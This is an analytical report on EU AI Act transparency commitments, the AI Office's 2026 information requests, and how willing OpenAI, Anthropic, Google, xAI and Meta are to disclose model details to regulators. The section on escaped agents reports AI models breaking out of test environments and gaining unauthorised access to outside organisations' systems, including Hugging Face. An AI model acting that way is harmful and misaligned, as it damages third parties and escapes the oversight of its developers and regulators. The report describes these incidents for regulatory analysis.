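| Size of the data | Two significant figures | Adds a version with one significant figure for national authorities |
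| Training compute | Two significant figures | Adds an order of magnitude for national authorities |
| Training time | Days and hardware days | Adds four ranges for national authorities |
| Description of the training process | 200 words | 400 words |
| Models that this one builds on | Names, with their documentation or a link to it | Names only, if the model is a modified version of one already on the market |
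| Personal data in training | Methods for addressing how common it is | Methods for detecting personal data that would lead to unlawful processing |
| User data | Which products and services it came from | No such question |
| Extra items for systemic-risk models | Fields on the Form | Moved to the safety and security chapter |
| Keeping old versions | Ten years after the model leaves the market | Ten years after the model reaches the market |

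In the draft, only the number of parameters had both an exact and a coarse version. Data size, compute and training time each had a single version, so a national authority would have received either the precise figure or nothing. The final Form adds coarser versions of all three, but the AI Office still gets the same precision as in the draft.

This fits the idea that companies are more comfortable disclosing to one confidential recipient than to many. But no developer's published comments on these fields have turned up, so it isn't clear who wanted the coarser versions, and the drafters may have added them on their own initiative. Annex XI lists all these quantities, so the drafters could change how precisely signatories would report them to the AI Office, but they couldn't remove the underlying duty.

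Some of the other changes do reduce what the AI Office can learn from the Form. For instance, Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly to imitate the larger Behemoth, and the draft's question about models that a model "builds upon" might have covered this. The question in the final version wouldn't, because Maverick isn't a modified version of Behemoth and Meta hadn't put Behemoth on the market. The narrower question on personal data also lets a developer say less about data it believes it processes lawfully.

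The draft's extra fields for systemic-risk models included a question about where the architecture departs from standard designs. The answer would probably have been among the most commercially sensitive on the Form, and the final version omits the question. Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter still covers a detailed description of the architecture, but a signatory has more freedom to decide what that means.

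The drafters made the pledge firmer. In the draft, signatories promised to respond "in a timely manner" and only where the information was "strictly necessary" for the regulators' tasks. In the final measure, they promise to meet the deadline in the AI Office's request, and the word "strictly" is gone. The drafters also added an explicit reservation for trade secrets, but it applies to extra questions from downstream developers, not to requests from the AI Office. The text that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed therefore gives them more protection when downstream developers request information than when the AI Office does.

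### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be too late because Euractiv reported on the requests on 26 August.

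There were two sets of questions:

| Subject | Recipients | What the AI Office wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | How they prevent humans or AI from stealing the model; how much access they give outside testers and how they use outside safety advice; how they monitor the model after release |
| Copyright | More than 30 AI companies | How they comply with EU copyright law, and what data they trained on |

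Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions didn't go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. So a company that didn't receive them may have been cooperating well. The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published a training-content summary or, according to Euractiv, hadn't answered informal requests. Mondaq describes the recipients as companies that had neither published a summary nor answered the requests. On either account, a sizeable group of companies had failed to do something the law required or the regulator had informally requested.

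The Commission didn't name any recipients of its requests at first. dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, had also received requests. The Commission hasn't said publicly whether Google, xAI or Meta received one. By early August, the AI Accountability Lab had found at least one training-content summary each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so these four companies may have avoided the copyright questions.

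None of the published accounts mentions a question about parameters, training compute or energy, though the AI Office could have asked about them without saying so. Mätzler, whose company represents AI developers in the EU, says the requests show that the AI Office expects developers to have drafted the necessary documentation by now. But the safety questions that Virkkunen described are about a developer's practices and its duties for systemic-risk models, so a complete answer might contain none of the figures missing from the system cards.

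#### Did the companies have to answer?

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU law enforcement, a simple request is usually milder than a request by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, but it risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer.

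It's less clear how far this applies to requests about models. Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding in general, and dpa describes the requests to the Chinese companies as binding. According to Euractiv, companies must answer, but the Commission can fine a company only if it also fails to answer a second request. A company could therefore probably have ignored the August letter without an immediate penalty. This makes an answer slightly better evidence of willingness than it would be if silence led directly to a fine, though any company that ignored the letter would have expected a tougher letter to follow.

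Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She didn't say whether the replies were complete.

#### Questions about escaped agents

On 6 November 2026, the Friday before Virkkunen spoke, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems.

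The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. So a regulator may lack information because the company doesn't have it either, rather than because the company is hiding it. Similarly, a developer might leave its energy use out of its Annex XI documentation because it never measured it.

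A month earlier, the Commission had already considered the information the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the clearest public sign that what a company considers open enough may not satisfy the regulator.

The incidents also gave the companies a possible reason to refuse to answer regulators. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act could still apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have used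 the exemption to avoid answering. But they may have raised it in private, and both had already disclosed incidents publicly, so they had less information left to protect.

### Access to models and control over publication

Regulators can also learn about a model by testing it themselves. In May 2026, before the Commission could demand access, OpenAI offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber, a new model for cybersecurity work. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, without agreeing on access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos.

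The difference between the two companies looks smaller given a later report, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Anthropic may have had security concerns about the model, which it had released to only a small group of partners. Access to a model also wouldn't show the Commission how many parameters it has or how much computation went into training it, so a company could grant access readily and still withhold those figures.

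Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also sought significant control over what their outside testers publish, because they feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets. This closely resembles the distinction between regulators and the public, since the companies will let selected outsiders examine a model but want a say in who else learns the results. Their conduct toward testers is weaker evidence than their conduct toward regulators would be, however, because a company can choose its testers and negotiate a contract with them.

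### A test of willingness

Any test of willingness has to rely on public conduct. A reasonable one is to count a developer as willing to tell regulators something but not publish it if it meets three conditions:

1. It has pledged to give regulators the item.
2. It hasn't published the item.
3. It has shown no sign of refusing to give regulators the item.

The table applies this to the number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy for each developer's model in the 2025 sample.

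| Developer | Pledge | Published | Sign of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four | None | None known | Passes |
| Anthropic | All four | None | None known | Passes |
| Google | All four | None | None known | Passes |
| xAI | A detailed description of the architecture | None | Declined the transparency chapter | Unclear |
| Meta | None | Parameters and chip hours | Declined the whole Code | Doesn't pass |

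OpenAI has given the most evidence that it is willing to tell regulators. It has answered at least one formal request, offered access to a model before it had to, and set up a page for requesting its documentation. The main evidence against its willingness is the Commission's complaint about the information it had volunteered.

Anthropic's record is similar, except that its talks about Mythos were slower. It refused to publish information for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, calling it proprietary, but that doesn't conflict with a pledge to share information with the AI Office.

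Google's conduct also suggests that it would tell regulators, but the evidence is weaker because nobody outside the Commission and the company is known to have seen it respond to a request. Google worries that attackers could use figures on compute and parameters, which might make it hesitate to send them to a regulator. Its July 2025 complaint about trade secrets also suggests it might hesitate. But it gave the worry about attackers as a reason not to publish the figures, and it signed the Code despite its complaint, so neither statement is a sign that it would refuse.

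xAI's safety pledge covers a detailed description of its systemic-risk models' architecture, which would be hard to write without some indication of size. But xAI has made no pledge about training time or energy. It still has a legal duty to document both, and it may give the figures to the AI Office as readily as OpenAI does, though the test can't show whether it does.

Meta made no pledge to tell regulators, but that doesn't mean it is unwilling to. Its duty to document Llama 4 hasn't begun. Meta published the number of parameters, so it can obviously tolerate a regulator knowing that figure. For figures it hasn't published, such as total energy use, the only relevant conduct is its refusal to sign a code that also covers many other subjects.

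### Legal duty and willingness

A critic could fairly say that this test measures obedience rather than willingness. OpenAI must tell the AI Office how much compute it used for training if asked, and could be fined for refusing, so complying would not show that it wanted to share the figure.

Someone who files a tax return but won't tell the neighbours their salary is treating two audiences differently, and would probably be much more upset if the tax office published the return. Similarly, despite the objection, the test supports the claim that three developers accept disclosure to the AI Office as a condition of doing business in Europe but avoid publication where the law leaves them a choice. It doesn't show that they would volunteer the figures if the duty disappeared.

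Some of the companies' conduct was voluntary. By signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to be more precise than Annex XI requires, and xAI and Meta showed that a large company could decline. Developers also gave the AI Office information about systemic risks before it could compel them to. But they knew its powers were coming and had a reason to make a good impression, and the information was about risks rather than parameter counts.

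The third condition is the weakest part of the test. A refusal would normally become public only through a fine, a court case or a remark by an official, and the AI Office has had these powers for just a few months. Its new whistleblower tool may reveal false or incomplete answers sooner, but only to the AI Office. The lack of known refusals would mean more if the AI Office were known to have asked for the missing figures. A developer that intends to resist such a request may not have received one yet.
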